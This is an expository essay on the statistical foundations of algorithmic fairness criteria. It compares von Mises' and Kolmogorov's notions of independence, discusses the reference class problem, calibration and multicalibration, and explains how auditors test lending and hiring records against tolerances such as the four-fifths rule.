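For her, the tosses are not independent. Dawid points out that if they were, seeing 75 heads in the first 100 tosses would not change her forecast for the next one. De Finetti's theorem lets researchers keep the mathematics of i.i.d. data without believing in a distribution that generates people. The "unknown distribution" in their formulas can express the beliefs of someone who thinks the order of the data doesn't matter.

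Suppose the visitor regards the applicants within each group as exchangeable. She starts out thinking that all approval rates are equally plausible, and that one group's record says nothing about the other's. Once she has seen s approvals among n members of a group, her probability that the lender will approve the next member is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Her forecasts develop as follows:

| What she has seen | Next applicant from group A | Next applicant from group B |
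|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 decisions under Rule 1 | 301/602 = 50% | 201/402 = 50% |
| 1,000 decisions under Rule 3 | 361/602 = 60% | 41/402 = 10% |

If the lender has always followed Rule 3, the visitor's beliefs satisfy independence before she sees the record and violate it afterwards, even though the lender has not changed its behaviour.

If probabilities are degrees of belief, a fairness claim would be about some particular person's beliefs. The visitor's first impressions are of no use to an applicant with a complaint, and the lender has an interest in what it says it believes. Somebody who has studied the records is a better choice, but her forecasts follow the counts so closely that the lender might as well report the counts.

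Derr and Williamson object that this reading bypasses the objective world. De Finetti's theorem partly answers them. People who agree that a series is exchangeable, and who don't rule out any value of p in advance, will make increasingly similar forecasts as the record grows. But people can disagree about whether a series is exchangeable. Someone who suspects that the lender is becoming stricter will care about the order of the decisions, and someone who knows which branch each applicant went to will no longer treat the applicants as interchangeable. Höltgen and Williamson remark that methods based on exchangeability are open to criticisms similar to those they make of data-generating distributions.

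### One applicant, several probabilities

Suppose Maria belongs to group B and applies at branch 1 of the bank with two branches. What is the probability that she will get a loan?

| Reference population | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| All applicants to the bank | 50% |
| Group B applicants to the bank | 50% |
| All applicants at branch 1 | 70% |
| Group B applicants at branch 1 | 60% |

All four rates are correct. If we keep narrowing the group to people who share Maria's income, age, occupation and address, soon only she will be left, and the rate will be either 0 or 1.

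Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable data, which for Maria probably means group B at branch 1. This doesn't help when classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we think of him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. (The example needs slightly different numbers. If only ten people paid, including nine scouts and two Canadians, one of them must be both, and that can only be Alfred.)

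The problem remains if we give up frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that versions of the propensity and belief interpretations also have it. He thinks other versions escape it only by being "no-theory" theories. For beliefs, the question becomes which information to use. Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other exams, or from other students' results in statistics. Each method is reasonable for someone with only that information, but the answers will usually differ. Someone with all the results should take account of both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how.

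Fairness criteria avoid part of this problem because they are about groups, but the problem returns when people use the criteria to draw conclusions about individuals. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, examines the common argument that risk scores calibrated within groups "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Calibration within groups is a stricter relative of sufficiency. It requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in every group turn out to have the predicted outcome. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for women and men but not for the old and the young, and nothing in the statistics makes sex the right class for interpreting Maria's score. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, since we can always treat the people whom an imperfect one gets wrong as a group.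 Hu thinks the same difficulty affects every attempt to get from group statistics to fairness for individuals.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic. They admit that statistics alone can't settle the probability for a single person, but argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models have passed every test so far, but one gives each of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying and the other gives each of them 50%. Those applicants form a reference class. If 78% of them repay, the second model was badly wrong about them, and its makers can correct it. Researchers who repeat this procedure will never end up with two equally well-supported models whose predictions differ substantially for a large part of the population.

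Höltgen and Williamson reply that the argument assumes we can keep drawing people from a fixed distribution, as if the same people could come up again, and that somebody has already chosen the features that describe them. They are right that the argument can't guarantee steadily better predictions for people with unusual profiles. The check on the 1,000 applicants is less vulnerable to this objection because it only requires counting who repaid. But using the corrected model on new applicants still assumes that they resemble the old ones.

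## What follows if fairness criteria are stated in von Mises' terms?

Derr and Williamson restate demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency with a single definition. If a bank's applicants are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, its decisions form a sequence x, where x(i) is 1 if the bank approves applicant i and 0 if it doesn't. A sensitive group is also a sequence of zeros and ones, with s(i) = 1 if applicant i belongs to it. The decisions are fair to a set of groups if x is independent, in von Mises' sense, of every group in the set. The long-run approval rate within each group is then the same as the rate among all applicants.

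A sensitive group therefore works like a gambler's selection rule, except that it picks out applicants instead of coin tosses. Fairness means that the outcome is as frequent in the group as among all applicants.

### Three criteria, three kinds of collective

All three criteria use the same comparison and differ only in the collective they apply it to. Demographic parity applies it to the sequence of all decisions. Equalised odds applies it to the decisions about repayers and, separately, to those about defaulters. Sufficiency applies it to the true outcomes of approved applicants and, separately, to those of refused applicants.

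To translate the loan example, we have to imagine that applicants like the original 1,000 keep arriving forever in the same proportions:

| Criterion | Collective | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (Rule 1) | All decisions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equalised odds (Rule 2) | Decisions about repayers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| | Decisions about defaulters | 20% | 20% | 20% |
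| Sufficiency (Rule 3) | Outcomes of approved applicants | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| | Outcomes of refused applicants | 20% | 20% | 20% |

As the earlier example of sex and ethnic group showed, fairness to two groups does not guarantee fairness to their overlap, so the overlap must be listed separately. The choice of collective matters as much as the list of groups. At the bank with two branches, a group B applicant at branch 1 could complain that her group's approval rate there was 60% while group A's was 80%. Suppose we add "members of group B at branch 1" to the list and keep the whole bank's decisions as the collective. The bank now fails the test because the 60% rate is above its overall rate of 50%, which makes her group look favoured rather than disadvantaged. The test reflects her complaint only if the collective is branch 1's decisions.

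### Fairness as randomness

Von Mises called a sequence random with respect to a set of selection rules if it is a collective relative to that set. Derr and Williamson point out that this is their definition of fairness with "selection rule" in place of "sensitive group". They state as a proposition that a sequence with a limiting frequency p is fair to a set of groups if and only if it is random with respect to them. The proof consists of writing out both conditions, since each requires the frequency of ones among the members of every group to approach p.

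(The match is exact for groups with infinitely many members and a settled share of the applicants. A selection rule must pick infinitely many terms, but needn't have a settled share.)

Since the proposition follows from the definitions, it can't show that a lender is fairer or less fair than we thought. It also uses "random" in a very weak sense. Suppose a bank approves every odd-numbered applicant and refuses every even-numbered one, and applicants arrive as two women, two men, two women and so on. The bank approves one person from each pair, so its decisions are random with respect to sex, even though they are completely predictable.

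Derr and Williamson conclude that randomness is relative, because a sequence is random only with respect to some set of rules. The choice of sensitive groups is ethical, so they think the choice of randomness is too. By symmetry, they call fairness a modelling assumption.

Derr and Williamson use this against definitions of randomness that are supposed to hold everywhere. Under the best known, which Per Martin-Löf published in 1966, a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test a computer could carry out. Decisions that are random in this sense are fair to every group a program could select, but it is unclear what such groups have to do with ethics, or whether women are one of them. Derr and Williamson argue that if there were one correct definition of randomness, there would also be one correct definition of fairness, and the long debates about racism and sexism have never produced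 one.

This argument only works for someone who already treats "random" and "fair" as interchangeable. A mathematician can think Martin-Löf's definition of randomness is right for coin tosses and still choose the groups for judging bank loans on ethical grounds, using a different set of rules for each purpose.

### "Perfectly fair" data

Derr and Williamson interpret perfectly fair data as a sequence that is independent of every possible group. By Kamke's objection to von Mises, only a constant sequence meets this condition, and constant data are useless for prediction. Researchers sometimes overlook this when they write as if fairness methods were needed only because perfectly fair data are unavailable.

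The mathematics is right, but I doubt that many people who want fair data want it to be fair to every possible group. Data that include both approvals and refusals fail that test because one possible group is "everyone the bank refused", and nobody thinks that a bank discriminates against people merely by refusing them. People usually have a short list in mind, such as sex, race and religion, and Wald's theorem shows that a sequence can be fair to every group on such a list without being constant.

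Even the unlimited demand is less hopeless if we allow some tolerance. If a bank approves ten of 20 applicants, only 34% of the possible groups of ten have an approval rate of exactly 50%. But by the same count as in Höltgen and Williamson's example, 98% have a rate between 30% and 70%. Most possible groups therefore come fairly close to the overall rate without any intervention. The groups that people worry about are not typical, because wages, addresses and job histories are often correlated with sex and race.

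### What the change of foundation buys

The equivalence theorems imply that the same lenders ordinarily satisfy a fairness criterion whether it uses von Mises' definition of independence or Kolmogorov's product formula. With 1,000 actual applicants, both definitions are checked using the same table of counts, so a bank that violates demographic parity under Kolmogorov's definition also violates it under von Mises'.

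Von Mises' definition is harder to use carelessly. A researcher can write P in Kolmogorov's product formula without explaining what it measures, but to specify a collective she has to decide whose decisions belong to it. Fairness criteria stated in his terms also detect discrimination against groups whose share shrinks towards zero.

However, a careful user of Kolmogorov's theory can also specify the population, as he instructs in his two pages on experience. Von Mises' version also requires an endless sequence, which no bank has. Adopting von Mises' theory therefore makes the assumptions more visible but somewhat less realistic, and it rarely changes the conclusion.

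### Fair predictors and coin tosses

Data are seldom fair as collected, so programmers adjust predictions until they meet a fairness criterion. Derr and Williamson describe this as introducing randomness after the fact, and call fair predictors "randomizers". The term could mean that the predictions end up independent of the sensitive groups, which is true by definition for demographic parity. It could also mean that the program uses chance, but often it doesn't.

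Suppose a bank ranks the applicants in each group by credit score and approves the top half of each. This gives demographic parity with a different cut-off for each group, without making any decision at random. Conversely, a bank could decide every application at random and still violate parity, for example with a 60% chance of approval in group A and 10% in group B.

Equalised odds is harder to reach with cut-offs alone, because moving a cut-off changes the true positive rate and the false positive rate together. If the scores separate repayers from defaulters better in one group than in the other, there may be no pair of cut-offs that equalises both rates, except by approving everyone or no one. The method that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016 therefore generally makes some decisions at random.

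Suppose a program recommends 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, but only 40% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group B. The bank can toss a fair coin for each recommended applicant from group A and approve only those who get heads. Group A's rates fall to about 40% and 10%, the same as group B's. This makes the treatment of the two groups fair, but it turns away about 120 of group A's repayers and helps nobody in group B.

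Instead of tossing the coin, the bank could approve every second recommended applicant from group A, in order of arrival. This gives the same long-run rates as the coin if repayers are equally common in the odd and even places. In von Mises' terms, both methods work because they select applicants without changing the frequency of repayers.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) uses rules that cover both cases. The rules give each combination of score and group a probability of receiving the resource. An ordinary cut-off is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1.

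Derr and Williamson also use randomisation to explain why fairness usually reduces accuracy. An accurate predictor uses every connection between an applicant's features and repayment, including connections with sensitive attributes, and a fairness criterion forces it to discard some of these. This explanation is convincing for demographic parity, which rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. But a bank with a perfect predictor would satisfy equalised odds without losing any accuracy. Its decisions about repayers would be 1111…, which is random with respect to every group, but "randomisation" is an odd term for decisions based on perfect knowledge.

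### Calibration across many groups

Derr and Williamson suggested that future work could connect randomness and fairness through calibration, the requirement that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the predicted outcome. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe the general idea as requiring outcomes to be indistinguishable from random draws from the predictions. Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, extends calibration to many groups at once, including overlapping ones.

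*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines multicalibration by a guessing game. A program gives each applicant a score, her predicted probability of repaying. We then invent a second outcome for her by tossing a coin that comes up "repays" with that probability. A tester sees an applicant's group, her score and one outcome, and tries to tell whether the outcome is real or invented. The scores are multicalibrated, within an error ε, if for each group on the list the probability of any pattern the tester could look for differs by at most ε between the real and the invented data. If the tester can't see the score, the condition is weaker and is called multiaccuracy.

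In the loan example, 300 people in group A and 100 in group B would really repay. Three ways of scoring them give these results:

| Scores | Invented repayers on average (A / B) | Can a tester who sees the group tell? | And one who also sees the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 240 / 160 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for 300 people in A and 100 in B, picked by lot, and 0 for the rest | 300 / 100 | No | Yes |
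| 0.5 for everyone in A, 0.25 for everyone in B | 300 / 100 | No | No |

The lottery in the middle row adapts a two-person example from Dwork and colleagues. It is multiaccurate because it gets the totals right in both groups. But in the invented data everyone with a score of 1 repays, whereas only half of the people in group A with that score really do.

A computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed program, yet they count as pseudorandom if no test in some class can distinguish them from coin tosses. The repayments in the last row are similar. To a tester who knows only group and score, the repayments in group A look like tosses of a fair coin, but a tester who could see the applicants' payslips might predict them quite well.

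Dwork and colleagues use this link to carry results over from cryptography. Cryptographers look for small programs whose output passes far more powerful tests, but Dwork and colleagues show that, in general, a multiaccurate predictor can't be simpler than the tests it has to pass. The number of cases one of their algorithms needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although it grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

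### A gambler against the scores

A later paper, *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (Derr and Williamson, 2024), connects calibration with von Mises' gambler. In effect, each score is the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the applicant repays, and the gambler may buy or sell tickets at that price. If every score is 0.4, she buys tickets on all 600 members of group A for £240 and collects £300. She also sells tickets on all 400 members of group B for £160 and pays out £100, for a total profit of £120. If the scores are 0.5 for group A and 0.25 for group B, she breaks even on both.

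If she buys a ticket on every member of a group, her profit is

(number of members) × (average outcome − average score).

Calibration on a group, in the sense of equal averages, therefore means that the gambler can't profit by betting on or against the group as a whole. If she can also choose her bets by score, she can profit from the lottery in the middle row of the table by selling tickets at £1 on people many of whom will default.

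A collective is the special case in which every forecast is the same number, p. For von Mises' kind of randomness, Derr and Williamson say that outcomes are random relative to the forecasts exactly when the forecasts are calibrated on average for the chosen gamblers. For a stricter definition of randomness, related to Martin-Löf's, they show that outcomes are random if the forecasts are calibrated against one very powerful gambler, but they regard the converse as only roughly true.

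This supports the slogan that fairness is randomness, but here the outcomes are random given the scores, whereas demographic parity requires the decisions to be random with respect to group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the condition as independence of outcome and group given the score, which is sufficiency applied to scores. It adds that when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

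Suppose the bank uses the scores in the last row of the table and approves everyone who scores at least 0.4. It then approves all of group A and nobody in group B, even though the scores are multicalibrated for both groups. With more groups on the list, such as people with steady jobs, the scores would become finer and some members of group B might get loans, but multicalibration would still not require equal approval rates.

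### Who chooses the groups?

Derr and Williamson write, "However one defines randomness, it is an ethical choice". They are right that choosing sensitive groups is an ethical matter. But the same formula can express an assumption or a demand, and the right response to data that don't fit it differs between the two. A lender who assumes that repayment is random with respect to group, and then finds repayment rates of 50% and 25%, should give up the assumption. If a regulator demands that approvals be random with respect to group, and finds approval rates of 50% and 35%, the lender should change her decisions.

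Some assumptions about randomness have ethical consequences. A lender who assumes that repayment doesn't depend on group might score everybody 0.4, which underrates group A and overrates group B. But Derr and Williamson also give the example of a penguin colony in which having flu is random with respect to sex. A vet who assumes this may be mistaken about penguins, but it's hard to see what ethical choice she has made. They also distinguish this "horizontal" randomness, between two attributes, from the "vertical" randomness of the i.i.d. assumption, which concerns how individuals relate to each other. The i.i.d. assumption doesn't specify any groups, so nobody has to choose them on ethical grounds.

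A lender can also have purely financial reasons for choosing groups. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines calibration without infinite sequences. Predictions are calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on every set of events with the same stakes, they correctly predict a decision-maker's total gain or loss.

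Suppose 100 people borrow £1,000 each and another 100 borrow £10,000 each, and the lender gives all of them an 80% chance of repaying. 90 of the small borrowers and 70 of the large ones repay. The predictions are calibrated overall, since 160 people were expected to repay and 160 did. But if defaulters pay back nothing, the lender expected to lose £220,000 and actually loses £310,000. To predict her losses, she needs calibration within each loan size, whether or not she cares about fairness.

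Choosing the groups also leaves open what it means to be calibrated on them. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) identifies two main purposes of calibration. Forecasts should come true in the sense the forecaster intended when stating them, and people who act on forecasts should be able to estimate their losses. The paper discusses a Wisconsin system that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time and sorts them into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. Its predicted probabilities didn't match graduation rates, even on average within the risk categories. But pupils in the high-risk category did graduate least often, so the label was accurate in that weaker sense. A school authority that wanted the system to be calibrated for both boys and girls would still have to decide which sense of accuracy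 it meant.

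## What can counts of actual decisions show about independence?

An auditor who checks a bank for demographic parity works from a finite list of applicants that records each one's group and the bank's decision. She does not observe an infinite sequence of decisions or a probability distribution.

### Exact equality

Suppose the list has 1,000 applicants, 601 of them in group A, and the bank approved k applicants in all. For the product formula to hold in this population, the number of approved applicants from group A must be exactly

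601k / 1,000.

The number of approvals in group A, 601k/1,000, must also be a whole number. Since 601 and 1,000 have no common factor above 1, k, the total number of approvals, has to be a multiple of 1,000, so the bank can satisfy demographic parity only by approving nobody or everybody. If group A had 600 members, k could be any multiple of 5, which would give the bank 201 possible totals instead of two. Few people would think that a bank's ability to be fair should depend this much on one applicant's group.

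Whatever k is, though, the bank can choose whom to approve so that the two rates differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. With 500 loans, for example, it could approve 300 of the 601 (49.9%) and 200 of the 399 (50.1%). The smallest possible gap can be larger when the groups are small. If a bank has six loans to share between seven applicants from one group and ten from another, the closest it can get is to approve two of the seven (29%) and four of the ten (40%).

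Exact equality would also be strange to expect from an impartial process. If a bank tossed a fair coin for each of 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, the two approval rates would be exactly equal only about 1% of the time. Similarly, *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) notes that a program trained on a finite sample can hardly ever achieve exact equality in the population, because the data vary by chance. A fairness criterion therefore needs some tolerance, and the tolerance must be much larger to allow for chance than to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers.

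### How large a gap to allow

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes two ways to set a tolerance for unequal approval rates. We can require the lower rate to be at least some fraction of the higher one, or limit the difference between them. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) applies the second to equalised odds, with a tolerance of 0.05 as an example. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) replaces each equality with a pair of inequalities, so that a programmer can choose how much slack to allow in each.

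The two kinds of tolerance can disagree:

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio | Within 5 points? | Ratio at least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 89% | No | Yes |
| 4% and 2% | 2 points | 50% | Yes | No |

A ratio also depends on whether we count approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 96% have a ratio close to 1, but the corresponding refusal rates are 2% and 4%, so one group is refused twice as often. This choice doesn't affect exact independence, because approvals are independent of group whenever refusals are.

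Researchers also call a fairness criterion "relaxed" when it equalises a smoother quantity in place of the number of approvals. They use the smoother quantity because the number of approvals jumps whenever somebody's score crosses the cut-off, which is awkward for training methods that improve a program by small adjustments. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) cites *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, by Lohaus and colleagues, for the finding that a model can equalise the smoother quantity and still be unfair.

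An auditor should count the decisions themselves rather than compare a substitute such as average scores, which can be equal when approval rates differ. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but a bank that approves scores above 0.5 approves all of group A and half of group B.

### A gap of five points

If the bank approves 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B, the approval rates are 50% and 45%. Under the product formula, group A would receive 60% of the 480 loans, or 288, which is 12 fewer than it actually receives.

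To judge whether chance could explain this, statisticians usually start with the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 400) ≈ 0.032.

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, so here it runs from about −1 to 11 points. If auditors calculated such intervals for many suitable datasets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the gap they were trying to estimate. This interval contains zero, so the record is compatible with parity. But it is also compatible with a 10-point advantage for group A, so a bank that reports "no significant difference" hasn't shown that it treats the groups equally.

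An observed gap of zero doesn't show that independence holds either. Rule 2 in the earlier loan example approves exactly 80% of repayers in both groups, but with 300 repayers in one group and 100 in the other, the interval for the difference in true positive rates runs from −9 to 9 points.

The interval's usefulness depends on which applicants the auditor wants to know about. If she only wants to know about these 1,000, she already knows the gap is 5 points and can ignore the interval. If she wants to know about next year's applicants, the interval is a guide only if they resemble this year's, because the standard error doesn't allow for any change in who applies or at which branch. The textbook derivation concerns the gap in a distribution that supposedly generated the applicants, rather than the gap in either group, so it is of little help to anyone who doubts that such a distribution exists.

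Another method, Fisher's exact test, requires fewer assumptions. Raghavan and Kim discuss it in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* as one of a family of tests that compare positive outcomes across groups. We keep the 1,000 applicants and the 480 loans fixed and consider every possible way of distributing the loans. In about 14% of them, group A's total differs from 288 by at least 12.

This is pure counting, like Höltgen and Williamson's argument about splitting a finite population. To treat it as evidence about the bank, the auditor must also assume that every distribution of the loans would be equally probable if group made no difference. She can then use Kolmogorov's Principle B, under which she should not expect a very improbable event on a single occasion. A probability of 14% is not small enough to rule out that group made no difference.

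### Applicants who are not independent of each other

The standard error formula adds up the variation in each applicant's decision separately, so it is correct only if the decisions about different applicants are uncorrelated, which they are if the applicants are independent of each other.

Suppose instead that people apply in batches of ten from the same employer, that everyone in a batch belongs to the same group, and that the bank approves or refuses whole batches according to the employer's finances. The auditor then has 100 separate decisions, not 1,000. In general, if any two decisions in a batch of m have correlation ρ, the variance is

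1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as the usual formula gives. Here m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the standard error is √10 times as large, or about 10 points, and the interval runs from −15 to 25. The counts of approvals and refusals are the same as before.

Dependence can also make the formula's standard error too large. If the bank ranks each group's applicants every week and approves exactly the top half, both approval rates are always 50%, but the formula still gives a standard error of about 3 points.

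An auditor who knows the applicants' employers can look for batches. Other kinds of dependence cannot be detected from the record. Suppose the bank tosses a coin each January to choose between two scoring programs, one that favours group A by 5 points and one that favours group B by the same amount. Over many years the groups do equally well, but one year's record reflects only one toss, however many people apply.

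The auditor can give independence a solid basis in one case, when she draws her sample by lot from existing files. If the bank has 100,000 old files and she draws 1,000 of them, the draws are very nearly independent because of how she makes them. The confidence interval then applies to the gap among those 100,000 people. It doesn't matter whether they applied in batches, because she picks files without regard to batch. But she can't draw lots from next year's applicants, so the method doesn't extend to them.

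### Penguins with flu

Derr and Williamson's example of an imaginary penguin colony helps to distinguish "horizontal" independence (between attributes such as sex and flu) from "vertical" independence (between individuals), neither of which guarantees the other.

Suppose a penguin colony has 50 females and 50 males, and ten of each have flu. Counting shows that flu is independent of sex in this colony. But the 20 sick penguins may all be in one corner, having infected each other, so one penguin's illness is good evidence of its neighbour's. In another colony, penguins might catch flu separately from the fish they eat, with a probability of 30% for males and 10% for females. Those cases are independent of each other, but flu depends on sex.

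The standard way to express independence between individuals is to give each penguin its own random variable. Derr and Williamson point out that the set of outcomes in this model no longer represents the colony, but an abstract source of randomness. The whole colony's health this winter is a single outcome. We can't test the product formula for penguins 17 and 18 by counting, because the winter happens once and each of them either has flu or doesn't. We could compare many pairs of neighbours, but then we would have to assume that the pairs are alike and don't affect each other much.

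The auditor's significance test relies on a kind of independence that itself needs a meaning. She assumes that applicants are independent of each other in order to test whether decisions are independent of group. Either could be true without the other, so the test isn't circular. But it won't show what independence means in the world, because it replaces a statement that counting can settle with one that counting can't.

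Derr and Williamson's version of von Mises' theory doesn't close this gap, because its selection rules, unlike his, can't depend on earlier results. If each decision within a group repeated the previous one 90% of the time, with half approved overall, the decisions could still be independent of group in their sense. But the true standard error over a long record would be about three times what the usual formula gives.

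An analysis can also assume independent draws twice. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, propose equalising error rates across individuals instead of groups. For example, a pupil in New York applies to many schools, so we can count how often the schools make mistakes about her. Their criterion allows at most a small share β of people to have an error rate more than α away from a common value.

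They prove that a program meeting this criterion on a large enough sample will also come close to meeting it for new people and new tasks. The proof requires the people to be independent draws from one distribution and the tasks to be independent draws from another. Their criterion means more to the individual, but the assumption about tasks looks harder to defend than the one about people, because schools in one city share applicants and copy each other's methods.

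### Fair in training, less fair afterwards

A program can satisfy a fairness criterion on the data it learned from but violate it on new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied this with neural networks that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data or income from US census data. They compared ordinary training with several methods that penalise unfairness, and trained 1,050 times for each point in their graphs.

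In an initial experiment on COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute, the parity gap was larger on new data than on the training data, both under ordinary training and under each of the three fairness methods tested. The increase was greatest with few training examples. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced the increase, and others as much as doubled it.

Laakom and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the expected increase, which depends on how much the trained model reveals about its training examples and on 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For a given total number of people, this sum is smallest when the groups are the same size. It is about 0.004 with 500 people in each group, and about 0.011 with 900 in one and 100 in the other. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest of four subgroups, such as group B's repayers.

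This suggested a remedy, which was to take half of every training batch from each group. The parity gaps on new COMPAS data, in percentage points, were:

| Method and attribute | 250 examples | 2,500 examples | 250, balanced | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP, gender | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| DiffDP, race | 5.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| HSIC, gender | 10.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover, gender | 12.8 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

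Balancing reduced the gap about tenfold in the best cases, but hardly at all for Prejudice Remover. The table also shows that a shortage of data isn't the only problem, since HSIC without balancing left a gap of about 10 points however many examples it had.

Part of a measured gap can be due to chance. Laakom and colleagues define the population gap as the average size of the gap across samples, ignoring its direction. This average is above zero even for a model with no long-run bias. If both groups have an approval rate of 50%, samples of 600 people from one group and 400 from the other show an average gap of 2.6 percentage points.

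The experiments probably understate what happens in practice. Laakom and colleagues pair data points and choose at random which member of each pair to train on, so the new data differ from the training data only by chance. But a court using such a program next year will see different defendants.

Even on the same test data, the result depends on which trained model is used. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times on the same census data and tested it on the same people each time. The runs differed only in the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, but the gap in error rates between women and men varied widely.

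Most of this variation came from the order of the examples, especially the most recent ones, and predictions for the under-represented group were the least stable. Ganesh and colleagues show that choosing the order for a single pass through the data can widen or narrow the gap with little effect on accuracy. A count of one model's decisions is therefore good evidence about that model but poor evidence about the method that produced it. The usual confidence interval is also misleading if a company trains 50 models and reports only the fairest.

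### Who belongs to which group?

So far the auditor has known every applicant's group. In practice a bank may have to guess it, for example from names, and wrong guesses change the rates.

Suppose the bank approves 60% of the 500 applicants in group A and 40% of the 500 in group B. If guesses of group membership are wrong for a quarter of each group, among approved and rejected applicants alike, the people listed under A are 375 members of A and 125 of B. The approval rate is then 55% for those listed under A and 45% for those listed under B, so the recorded gap is 10 points instead of 20. When the groups are the same size and both have error rate e, the recorded gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. More data would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

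Errors in recording applicants' groups can make equal approval rates look unequal if the errors are related to the decisions. Suppose the bank approves half of the 500 applicants in each group. It checks the identity of everyone it approves but guesses the group of those it refuses. If it wrongly lists 50 refused members of group B under A, group A appears to have 250 approvals among 550 applicants, or 45%, and group B 250 among 450, or 56%.

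What counts as an error isn't always obvious. Ganesh and colleagues used perceived gender as their sensitive attribute, including in experiments on photographs of faces. Perceived gender may differ from how a person describes herself. It is the relevant attribute for detecting whether a loan officer discriminates against people he takes to be women, but only a substitute if the complaint is that women as a group get fewer loans.

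### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators have used a simple test based on counts for decades. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule, the 80 percent rule mentioned earlier (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Selection rates of 50% and 45% pass, since 45% is 90% of 50%.

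The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. If two groups of 20 applicants each have a 50% chance of selection, and the applicants are independent, the lower observed selection rate will be less than 80% of the higher one about 46% of the time. The rule can also miss real differences. If the true chances are 50% and 37.5%, a ratio of 75%, two groups of 200 will still pass about 29% of the time. In 1979, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed that applying the rule to observed rates can often lead to large errors of both kinds.

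Errors in recording groups can also affect the result. The bank that guessed groups from names would pass with its recorded ratio of 82%, although the true ratio was 67%.

The Guidelines allow for some of this. A ratio below 80% may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 80% may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, for example, rates of 50% and 45% have a ratio of 90% but differ by about 22 standard errors. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider a longer period or the results of the same procedure elsewhere. The additional data help only if the other years or employers are comparable.

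The agencies normally look first at the whole selection process, and examine its stages only if the whole has an adverse impact. The whole process can have an adverse impact even if no single stage does. If a group passes each of three rounds at 90% of the other group's rate, every round satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 73%, which is below the 80% threshold.

The rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, and Raghavan and Kim report that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. They criticise it as a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. Courts also consider which people the plaintiffs have counted. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, a lower court had relied on the fact that non-white workers held a high percentage of cannery jobs and a low percentage of other jobs. The Supreme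 Court rejected that comparison and required the workers to identify the specific practices that caused the disparity.

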